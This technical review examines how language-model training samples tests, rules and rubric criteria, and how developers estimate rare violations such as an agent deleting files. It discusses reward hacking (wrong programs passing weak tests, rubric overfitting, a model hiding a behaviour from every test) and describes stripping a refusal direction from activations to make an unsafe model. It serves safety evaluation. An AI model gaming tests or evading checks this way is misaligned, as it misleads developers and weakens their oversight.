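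False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer uses η = 0.5, so that 25 of the 50 draws per step come from the whole suite, and the judge wrongly flags one clean output in 1,000. Over 10,000 steps, those draws check about 5,000 outputs on each test, which would produce about five false alarms per test. More than 99% of the tests would join the set at least once without any real violation, and the later they joined, the longer they would stay. As the set filled up, adaptive sampling would become little better than uniform sampling. The developer would prevent most of this by having a second, independent judge confirm each violation before the test joins the set.

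## Language-model training that uses only some rules and tests at each step

Developers usually write a language model's rules as principles, unit tests or marking criteria, and training turns the results of these checks into a reward. Several training methods use only some of the rules at a time. They choose them at random, by a fixed procedure or with another model, and the choice affects which faults training can correct.

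### One principle at a time

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot to be less harmful using 16 written principles instead of human ratings of harm. The researchers drew principles at random in both stages of training.

In the first stage, a model answered 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time in light of one randomly drawn principle, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chose the better of two answers to the same prompt according to one randomly drawn principle. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which then scored answers during reinforcement learning.

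With four draws from the 16 principles, any one principle has only a 23% chance of affecting a given prompt. But each principle was used to judge about 11,400 of the comparisons, and the preference model was trained on all of them, so its score reflected all 16 principles at every step of reinforcement learning. A developer who skips 950 of 1,000 tests at a step has no such combined score to cover the skipped tests.

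Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. They expected more principles to produce more varied answers, but didn't measure this. They also judged qualitatively that drawing from 16 principles made the preference model notably more robust than using only one. Many of the 16 principles were similar and described harm in general terms, which may be why adding more had little effect on harmlessness. Leaving out a rule that no other rule overlaps with, such as the one against deleting files, could matter much more.

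In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. It kept a few firm rules, called hard constraints, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic acknowledges that firm rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test. Claude models use the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether training still draws parts of the document at random, so the 2022 procedure may not describe current practice.

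### Fifteen unit tests per problem

Programmers test code with unit tests, which run a program on a fixed input and check the result. In reinforcement learning on code, the reward often depends on these tests. Agentica trained its 2025 coding model, *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, on about 24,000 problems with tests. The model solved 60.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, compared with 53% for the model it started from.

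According to The Decoder, a program earned a reward only if it passed every test it was given, but for problems with many tests, training used only the 15 hardest. *Open, Compact Code Generator* adds that the developers judged difficulty by input length, and that programs had 6 to 12 seconds to finish. Agentica's model card does not compare this training with a run that used every test.

Long inputs are good at exposing slow programs, but they can miss other faults. Suppose a problem has 200 tests, one of which uses an empty list, and a program fails only that test. An empty list is the shortest possible input, so it is never among the 15 longest, and the faulty program earns the full reward every time. A random draw of 15 tests would include it 7.5% of the time.

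A developer also has to check the tests themselves. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepCoder, found that several popular datasets had flawed or missing tests, which produced misleading rewards that destabilised training. They kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests. This removes problems whose tests reject the official solution, but not those whose tests are too easy to pass.

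### Wrong programs that pass

In 2023, the EvalPlus project added many more tests to HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, and showed that some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. Training data has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports the results of generating extra tests for existing problems. On one problem, the extra tests cut the false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. On another problem, the new inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time.

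Training on weak tests can do lasting damage to a model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported that when problems whose tests let wrong programs through were added, the model's accuracy on separate test problems dropped suddenly midway through training. A controlled experiment in *CodeContests+* (2025) found that training with better tests produced a better coding model. The variety of the tests matters as well as their number. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that less varied tests caught fewer faulty programs, so more faulty programs earned a reward.

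More tests can also make the reward worse, because some tests are invalid. In that 2026 work, a program generated about 200 tests per problem, and a filter rejected about 30% of them as invalid. A manual check found that about 10% of the tests that passed the filter were also invalid. If invalid tests are scattered at random and reject correct programs, only 21% of problems would have no invalid test among 15 (0.9^15). With all 140 remaining tests, almost every problem would have at least one. Under an all-or-nothing reward, correct programs would then almost never be rewarded, so using only a few tests can sometimes help.

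The researchers found that partial credit worked better than all-or-nothing rewards. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a correct program still earns about 90% when a tenth of the tests are wrong. Partial credit is less suitable for serious safety rules, because an agent that passes 199 tests and fails the deletion test would earn 99.5% of the reward.

Incorrect tests do less harm if incorrect programs don't pass them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores programs by how many model-generated tests they pass, and notes that incorrect programs rarely pass incorrect tests. Exceptions include problems with only two possible outputs, where an incorrect program can easily match an incorrect test by chance.

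### Choosing criteria from a rubric

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no unit tests. Developers can instead use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a judge model check which criteria an answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each training prompt its own rubric, generated by a language model. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, here 16, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

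The researchers then trained models with parts of the rubrics removed and tested them on 1,000 medical prompts. The model trained on all the criteria scored 37.2%, and the one trained on only the criteria labelled "essential" scored 34.9%. Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, left the score at 37.2%. Removing the labels that set the criteria's weights raised it to 38.8%, so a difference of a point or two may not mean much.

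The result for pitfalls, the part of a rubric closest to safety rules, doesn't necessarily mean that safety rules can be left out of training. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model may not be good at writing useful pitfalls, because doing so requires anticipating how the model being trained will fail. A criterion for a mistake that the model never makes can't affect training. An overall quality score could also stay the same while a rare, dangerous mistake became more common.

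Using fewer criteria can save money, depending on how the judge works. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that judging a full rubric takes more requests as the number of criteria grows. Their method selects which criteria to judge and scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO, but it also changes how the verdicts combine into a reward, so the selection may not explain the gain. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), checking every rollout against every rubric was the most expensive standard method per update. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) trains on at most five criteria per rubric section, choosing those worth the most points, and uses a fuller list for the final evaluation.

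Safety rules allow a similar choice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, drew up 100 rules and used them to label which of two answers was safer. A judge scored both answers on some of the rules, and the answer with the higher average won. The labels then trained a reward model. Li and colleagues compared several ways of picking the rules by testing how often the reward model preferred the right answer in 740 pairs:

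| Rules applied to each pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 93.9% |
| 5 drawn at random for each pair | 93.3% |
| 5 drawn once and used for every pair | 92.9% |
| 5 chosen by GPT-4 for each pair | 92.8% |
| 5 chosen by a trained selector for each pair | 95.1% |

Random draws needed a twentieth as many ratings as the full list and scored 0.6 points lower, a difference of about four pairs out of 740.

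The selector is meant to pick relevant rules on which the two answers differ most. It beat the full list by about nine pairs. It gained 13 pairs on one set of questions that a model should refuse, but lost six on questions that only sound dangerous and that a model should answer. Before the selector could be trained, a judge had to rate a large collection of answers on all 100 rules. Because the selector favours rules on which the answers differ, it tends to leave out a rule that both answers break.

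These figures measure how well a reward model compares two answers, not how often a chatbot trained with it would break a rule.

### Are changing tests harder to exploit?

The main argument for random subsets, apart from saving compute, is that a model can overfit a small fixed set of tests. It may learn a trick that passes those tests without learning the behaviour they are meant to measure. If the tests change at every step, the trick earns a reward less often.

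Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, compared full rubrics directly with random subsets. Their training rubrics had roughly 30 criteria on average. At each step, they dropped a random share of each rubric's criteria but always kept at least three. The reward was

R = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k,

where m_k is 1 if the draw keeps criterion k and 0 if it drops it, w_k is the criterion's weight, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. All 16 answers to a prompt faced the same subset. Otherwise, an answer could have won simply because it drew easier criteria.

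The same precaution applies to safety tests. If a developer runs the deletion test on only one of 16 rollouts, only that rollout can lose reward for deleting files, and any others that delete files will appear safe by comparison.

To detect overfitting, Yang and colleagues also had a stronger judge grade answers to new prompts every 20 steps. This judge was not used in training. With the full medical rubrics, the scores it gave rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept climbing to 72%. Late in training on science questions, most answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

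Random subsets reduced this decline. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Model size and subject | Full rubric | About half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion weights, science | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion weights, medicine | 23.2% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion weights, science | 41.6% | 43.7% |
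| 1.7 billion weights, medicine | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion weights, science | 34.4% | 37.8% |

The science results are fairly encouraging. The medical results are weaker evidence because Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once. When they repeated the medical run for the 4-billion-weight model with half the criteria dropped, it scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%, which eliminates the gain over the full rubric.

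Random subsets slowed the overfitting but didn't stop it. In the largest science experiment, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with full rubrics. Peak scores were about the same either way, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from using subsets. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than using them all, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

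Dropping criteria at random has less effect when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same trick and each is independently dropped half the time, at least one remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the runs they compared. Overlapping safety tests make a fault easier to catch, but they also make it easier for the model to keep being rewarded for a trick.

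None of this saved money, because the judge graded every criterion in a single request and the training code ignored some of the verdicts. Yang and colleagues also measured answer quality, not rare violations. Their result is evidence that varied rewards can reduce overfitting, but not that a developer can skip a safety test without harm.

The other evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues' reward model was 0.4 points more accurate with five random rules per pair than with five fixed ones, which means it judged about three more pairs correctly. Bai and colleagues saw signs of overfitting even with randomly drawn principles. After too much training, their chatbot added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many replies. The preference model stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning, so the randomness in its training labels couldn't make the reward vary during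 that stage.

In *MetaRubric* (2026), the criteria changed in response to the model's errors. Training again from the start with only the final rubric recovered 5.0% of the improvement in one comparison and 20.7% in another. This suggests that changing the criteria during training helped, but the changes weren't random. Adapting to the model can also lower scores. When Yang and colleagues gave more weight to criteria on which the 16 answers differed most, the medical score late in training was 27.0%, lower than with the full, unchanged rubric.

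No method of sampling criteria can make up for one that is missing from the list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which judges using a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. They attributed this to important failures that the rubrics left out. Random sampling also doesn't help if a model learns to hide a behaviour from every test.

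### Why a rare violation gives little training signal

For a rare violation, running the test every time may still teach the model very little. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage,

A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ,

where R_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

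Suppose the deletion test subtracts a penalty whenever a rollout deletes files without permission. If no rollout in the group does this, every advantage is the same as if the test had never run.

With a violation rate of one in 10,000, a group of 16 contains at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. The table extends this calculation to a whole training step, first for a test that checks every group and then for one that has an independent 5% chance of checking each group.

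| Groups of 16 per step | Chance of a penalty, every group checked | Chance of a penalty, 5% of groups checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.008% |
| 32 | 5.0% | 0.26% |
| 512 | 56% | 4.0% |

The DeepSeek run described earlier used 32 groups per step. At that size, the model would produce about 5.1 million rollouts over 10,000 steps. If the violation rate stayed the same throughout, full testing would penalise about 512 violations and sampled testing about 26.

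A single draw can also decide for the whole step, so that the test checks all 512 groups or none. This catches the same number of violations on average, but it lowers the chance of catching any at a given step from 4.0% to 2.8%, because separate draws for each group spread the checks more evenly.

Penalising a violation may not make it less likely. Suppose that, of 16 rollouts, eight fail their task and earn 0, seven succeed and earn 1, and one succeeds but deletes files, so a penalty reduces its reward to 0.8. The group's average is 0.49, so the rollout that deleted files still has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely, though by less than a clean success. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.53 to push its reward below the average. In a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, failing one lowers the reward by only about 0.03.

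GRPO also doesn't train the model to avoid a violation that happens every time on a particular prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 always makes the model delete files, all 16 rollouts in its group receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it. A deletion test used as an alarm would still catch the violation as soon as it checked the group.

Some methods avoid wasting effort on groups of answers that all receive the same reward. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) starts with four programs per problem and samples up to eight if all four receive the same reward. DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Agentica found this too slow and instead filtered some of its problems by difficulty before training.

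These methods do little to catch rare violations. Doubling a group from 16 rollouts to 32 raises the chance that it contains a one-in-10,000 violation from 0.16% to 0.32%. The rewards in a group usually differ for other reasons, such as whether the task succeeded, so nothing would prompt the program to sample more. Selecting criteria by recent failures has the same limit. *RISE-RL* (2026) ranks each criterion by its weight times the number of answers in the group that fail it. If no answer fails a criterion, its priority is zero, whatever its weight.

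False alarms can also outnumber the real penalties, here by about ten to one if the judge wrongly flags one clean rollout in 1,000. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if the judge tends to flag deletions the user asked for, the model will learn to avoid those too.

A developer can get more training signal by using tasks that provoke the violation. At the 12% deletion rate that Do and colleagues measured on file-management tasks, 87% of groups of 16 would contain at least one violation, about 540 times the share at a violation rate of one in 10,000. Raising testing from 5% to 100% multiplies the number of penalised violations by only 20. OpenAI used tasks that provoke violations when it had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training. This approach works only if the restraint the model learns on such tasks carries over to ordinary ones.

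## Estimating violation rates too low to observe directly

Tasks that provoke a violation can make it common enough to train on, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a violation rate of one in a million means 1,000 violations daily. Statistical methods can estimate such rates from far fewer outputs than plain sampling needs, and researchers have recently adapted several to language models.

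### Why plain sampling fails

Suppose a developer checks n independent outputs and divides the number of violations by n. The expected number of violations is nq. For small q, its standard deviation is about √(nq), so the relative error of the estimate is

√(nq) / nq = 1/√(nq).

For an error of 10%, nq must be 100, so the developer must see about 100 violations. At a rate of one in a million, that takes 100 million outputs. At the earlier price of $1.84 per agent rollout, one test on one checkpoint would cost $184 million. For a rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 100 billion outputs.

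With far fewer than 1/q outputs, the estimate is nearly always zero. Finding no violations in 100,000 outputs is about as likely at a rate of one in a million as at one in a trillion. The rule of three gives the same upper limit in both cases.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model, called the proposal, which breaks the rule more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability that the real model produces output y, and g(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let v(y) be 1 if y is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Then

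q = Σ p(y) v(y) = Σ g(y) × [p(y)/g(y)] × v(y),

where the sums run over all possible outputs. The last expression is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. The developer therefore draws n outputs from the proposal, gives each violation a weight of p(y)/g(y), adds up the weights and divides by n. The weights are easy to calculate for a language model, because it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes.

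Suppose a model deletes files in two ways. It runs a delete command in one output in 10 million and a careless clean-up script in nine in 10 million, for a total of one in a million. A good proposal distribution makes both 100,000 times as common, so 10% of its outputs are violations, each with a weight of 1/100,000. Among 1,000 outputs there are about 100 violations, and the estimate is 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. The relative error is about 10%, the same as from sampling 100 million outputs from the real model.

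Now suppose the proposal produces the delete command in 10% of outputs but runs the script no more often than the real model does. The developer again sees about 100 violations in 1,000 outputs. Each now has a weight of one in a million, so the estimate is one in 10 million, a tenth of the true rate.

The method is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct. In about one repetition in 1,100, a script deletion turns up with a weight of 1, and the estimate rises to about one in 1,000. This is 1,000 times too high, which offsets all the low estimates in the average. A developer who runs the method once will almost certainly get a low estimate.

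The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, doesn't help here. It equals (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, and it falls when a few violations have much larger weights than the rest. All 100 weights here are equal, so it takes its maximum value of 100. Yang and colleagues explain that this happens because the violations the proposal neglects would have the largest weights but are also the least likely to appear in the sample.

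A good proposal is harder to build for long outputs, because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the real model gives each of 500 tokens a probability 1% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.01^500, or about 145.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting draws every output from the real model. It divides the path to a violation into stages and copies the runs that get furthest. Suppose an agent opens a folder outside its task in one run in 100, writes a delete command for that folder in one in 100 of those runs, and executes the command without asking in one in 100 of those. The chance of all three is one in a million.

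The developer starts 30,000 runs and keeps the roughly 300 that open the wrong folder. Copying each of these 100 times restores the total to about 30,000, and the copies then diverge because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. About 300 copies write the delete command, and the developer copies each of those 100 times again. About 300 of the final 30,000 execute the command. The estimated violation rate is the product of the three observed shares, each about 1%, which gives about one in a million.

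If the copies were independent, a relative error of about 10% would take 90,000 partial runs instead of 100 million complete ones. The real error is larger because copies of the same run share its early steps. To copy an agent's run, the developer must also copy the computer the agent is working on, including all its files.

Splitting helps only if runs show signs of an approaching violation. If the agent can also delete files without first opening the wrong folder, this scheme discards those runs at the first stage and underestimates the rate. Later versions of the method keep some of the runs that seem less likely to end in a violation and give them larger weights. This removes the bias but leaves a large random error.

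### One prompt, many prompts and the worst prompt

A violation rate can mean three things. Suppose users send a million different prompts equally often. One prompt makes the model delete files half the time, and each of the others does so once in 10 million attempts. The risk for a typical prompt is then one in 10 million, the average risk across all the prompts users send is about six in 10 million, and the risk for the worst prompt is 50%.

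Red-teaming is a search, by people or programs, for the prompts that make a model behave worst. A successful search shows the developer that a violation is possible and provides an example to fix. The violation's probability also depends on how often users send that prompt and on the dangerous prompts the search missed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others that will occur.

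A red-teaming search can still help estimate a violation rate. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can serve as the proposal distribution in importance sampling if the developer can calculate how much more often it picks each prompt than the original distribution would.

### Estimating the risk over a distribution of prompts

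The usual formulation of this problem for language models comes from Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who call it low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how likely a model's output is to have a given property when inputs are drawn from an exactly specified distribution and the probability is too small to estimate by plain sampling.

The researchers used very small models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words. The model always chose its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token. For each model and kind of text, they ran the model on 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs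 of the model.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of sampling input tokens that made the target output more likely, treating each position separately. The other changed one input token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs with a high score for the target. Both gave better estimates than the other two methods, which extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

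The better of the extrapolation methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each set of activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs, turning n real inputs into n² artificial combinations. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find at least some inputs that cause the event. That can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function produce a chosen output, but the chance of each output is known because the function behaves as if it were random.

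In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to activations, using the same models and texts. They scored each set of activations by how far the target token was ahead of or behind the most likely other token, and the event occurred when the target token was ahead. At each stage they kept the activations with the best scores, copied them and changed the copies slightly, in a way that favoured activations typical of the input text.

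For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

The best method depended on how the comparison penalised errors. Wu and Hilton used a penalty of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead used a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates. With roughly equal penalties,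 their method scored best on two of the three model sizes and nearly tied on the third. With heavy penalties for underestimates, Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored best because it tends to overestimate. A developer might reasonably prefer overestimates when the violation is dangerous.

Even the reference values are uncertain. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four hits, so the relative error is about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their method may find activations that no real text can produce, and they describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certification. Neither paper tested anything as complicated as an agent deleting a file. A developer worried about one particular token could filter it out.

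*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to full-size models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their weights. A fixed formula turns a short list of random numbers into a prompt. The method keeps the prompts that lead to the worst responses, varies them and repeats this at stricter thresholds. With as few as 200 evaluations, it estimated the probability of very long responses on all the models and of repetitive ones on the ten open models. However, these probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, and they changed when the researchers built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say the results should not be read as rates in real use.

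### Estimating the risk for one prompt

A model that refuses a harmful request once may accept it on another try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, sampling tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

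Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the risk for each request from fewer answers, drawing those answers from an unsafe version of the same model. To make this version, they compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly removed that direction while the model wrote. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they could mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and used them for all.

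The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in tests on two of the models with 20 questions each.

The smallest estimates are much less certain. One is as low as five in a trillion, but the reference values came from only 10,000 answers per request. At a risk of one in 10,000, that many answers would contain just one harmful answer on average. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. If the unsafe model rarely produced some kind of harmful answer, as in the clean-up script example, this comparison probably wouldn't reveal it.

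Small changes in wording could change the risk enormously. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated risk for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million, but it was 28% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A low risk for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low when people ask the same thing in other words.

Yang and colleagues instead build the proposal by training the model to produce the event more often, while penalising it for moving too far from the original. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal concentrates on a few ways of causing the event, and the estimates are far too low.

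The training needs a signal that leads toward the event before it has ever occurred. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding any delete command. This would also produce harmless attempts, but they only waste some samples. A signal that ignored one way of deleting data would be worse, because the penalty can't correct for that omission.

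They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. In the main test, the event was a certain token appearing anywhere in the output. Estimates for this event can be checked unusually well because the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, so each output adds some information about the rate even if the token never appears. For token events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used to train the proposal. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 outputs from the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events rarer than one in 10 million.

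*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting, which needs no proposal distribution. The model writes many answers at once and pauses at set points. At each pause, the program sorts the unfinished answers into groups and continues about the same number from each, copying answers in promising groups that have few and dropping some from large, ordinary groups. It adjusts the answers' weights to match, so the estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed.

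The choice of groups does affect the random error. One test estimated how often a model with 33 million weights, writing children's stories, would produce a toxic one. The probability was about one in 80,000. The best version grouped unfinished stories by the model's activations early on and by a toxicity score later, and it needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout took 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, because a story's opening words reveal little about its ending. Random groups took more than five times as many.

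Even the best version was imprecise. Over 40 repetitions with 14,336 samples each, the standard deviation of its estimates was larger than the probability being estimated. Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The three requests in their main results had risks between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure with fairly little compute.

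Their most useful result for safety testing is that the best versions of splitting stayed accurate when the definition of a violation changed. They first estimated how often the story model exceeded a strict toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. This raised the true probability from 0.004% to 0.029%. Two methods that aim their samples at the original event, including the one by Angell and colleagues, then gave estimates about 60% too low because their samples contained too few of the milder cases. The best versions of splitting stayed within about 2% at the lowest threshold. A developer who expects to revise a rule therefore has a reason to prefer splitting, even if it saves fewer samples.

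The savings of 2, 10 to 20 and 800 times come from different events and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Rarer events also allow larger savings, since the number of samples that plain sampling needs grows in proportion to 1/q.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues asked how bad the worst prompt will be once a model has received far more prompts than the developer could test. They first estimate the risk for each prompt in a small sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests a pattern for the highest risks:

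−ln p_max(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here p_max(n) is the highest risk expected among n prompts, and C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit C and k to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample, then extend the curve to larger n.

Suppose the highest risk is about 10^−6 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the highest risk is 0.2% (10^−2.7) among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% (10^−1.8) among 100,000. The developer can therefore anticipate a problem even though no tested prompt has a risk above one in 10,000.

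The researchers tested this on Claude models with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts underestimated it 72% of the time, since ordinary prompts are little help in predicting extreme ones.

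They also forecast the chance of at least one violation when the model answers each prompt once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause a violation. With 100,000 prompts that each have a risk of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the model can calculate without writing an answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt's risk would exceed 50%. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be riskiest, and they assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users send new kinds of prompts.

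Angell and colleagues used their own risk estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen prompts, and the predictions were accurate. Their 7,725 prompts consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and they split these at random into a known and an unseen part. The test was therefore easier than it sounds, because nearly every unseen prompt had other rewordings of the same request in the known part.

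### Exaggerating the difference between two checkpoints

During training, a developer may care less about a violation's exact rate than about whether recent training has made it more common. In 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, proposed model-diff amplification for this purpose. It compares the scores that an old and a new checkpoint give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the change:

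amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

The model then generates text using the amplified scores. The scores are logarithms of probabilities plus a constant, so amplifying them multiplies a token's new probability by (new probability / old probability)^α. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose a single token decides whether an agent deletes a file, and training has raised its probability from one in a million to one in 100,000. With α = 3, the amplified probability is about 10^−5 × 10³, or 1%. A test with 300 outputs would then have about a 95% chance of finding the violation, compared with 0.3% if the outputs came from the new checkpoint itself.

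The 1% rate is for the amplified model and differs from the new checkpoint's rate. To estimate the new checkpoint's rate, the developer could use importance sampling, with the amplified model as the proposal distribution. If the developer only needs an alarm, it may be enough to read the violations and judge whether the new checkpoint could plausibly produce them. Too large an α can make the text incoherent or produce behaviour that the new checkpoint would almost never show.

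Model-diff amplification makes a violation easier to find only if training has made it more common between the two checkpoints. If both checkpoints delete files in one output in 100,000, amplification leaves the rate about the same, and if training has made deletion rarer, amplification makes it rarer still. The choice of the older checkpoint therefore affects which violations the method can reveal. Comparing each checkpoint with one from shortly before could reveal a transient violation, and comparing it with the model from before reinforcement learning could reveal a slow drift. Anthropic used the method to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the system card, which reports the model's safety tests.

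### Which methods are cheap enough to use during training

The sampled scheme from the earlier example judges 1,000 outputs per step across all its tests. The table compares this with the work each method needs for one violation on one checkpoint.

| Method | Work needed | Main obstacle during training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 10% error at 1 in 10,000 | 1 million outputs | Cost |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | About 500 to 1,000 outputs per prompt | Covers one prompt at a time |
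| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Training a proposal, then at least 128 outputs per prompt | Each violation needs its own proposal |
| Splitting (Liu and colleagues) | About 1,000 to 14,000 outputs per prompt | Small savings so far |
| Forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | One calculation per prompt for a fixed answer, or at least 100 outputs per prompt | A fixed answer covers only one form of the violation |
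| Model-diff amplification | A few hundred outputs, with two models running | Gives no rate without reweighting |

Model-diff amplification is the easiest method to run often, because the developer already has the old checkpoints and can reuse one set of amplified outputs for many tests. Forecasting with fixed answers also takes little compute, since 1,000 prompts require 1,000 short calculations per checkpoint. A steady rise in the highest risks would be a warning even if the forecast were inaccurate.

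A steered proposal is practical for a few serious rules at a few checkpoints. With 20 prompts and 500 outputs per prompt, one deletion test takes 10,000 outputs, as many as the sampled scheme judges in ten steps. Running all 1,000 tests this way on a single checkpoint would take 10 million outputs, as many as the scheme judges in the whole run. Trained proposals make more sense before release, when the weights no longer change and the developer needs to estimate how often the worst violations occur.

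A developer could reduce the computation needed for importance sampling by reusing outputs across checkpoints, which the formula allows. The developer can draw 10,000 outputs from one unsafe proposal and have the judge label them once. For each later checkpoint, the developer only has to recalculate p(y), which is much faster than generating new outputs because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

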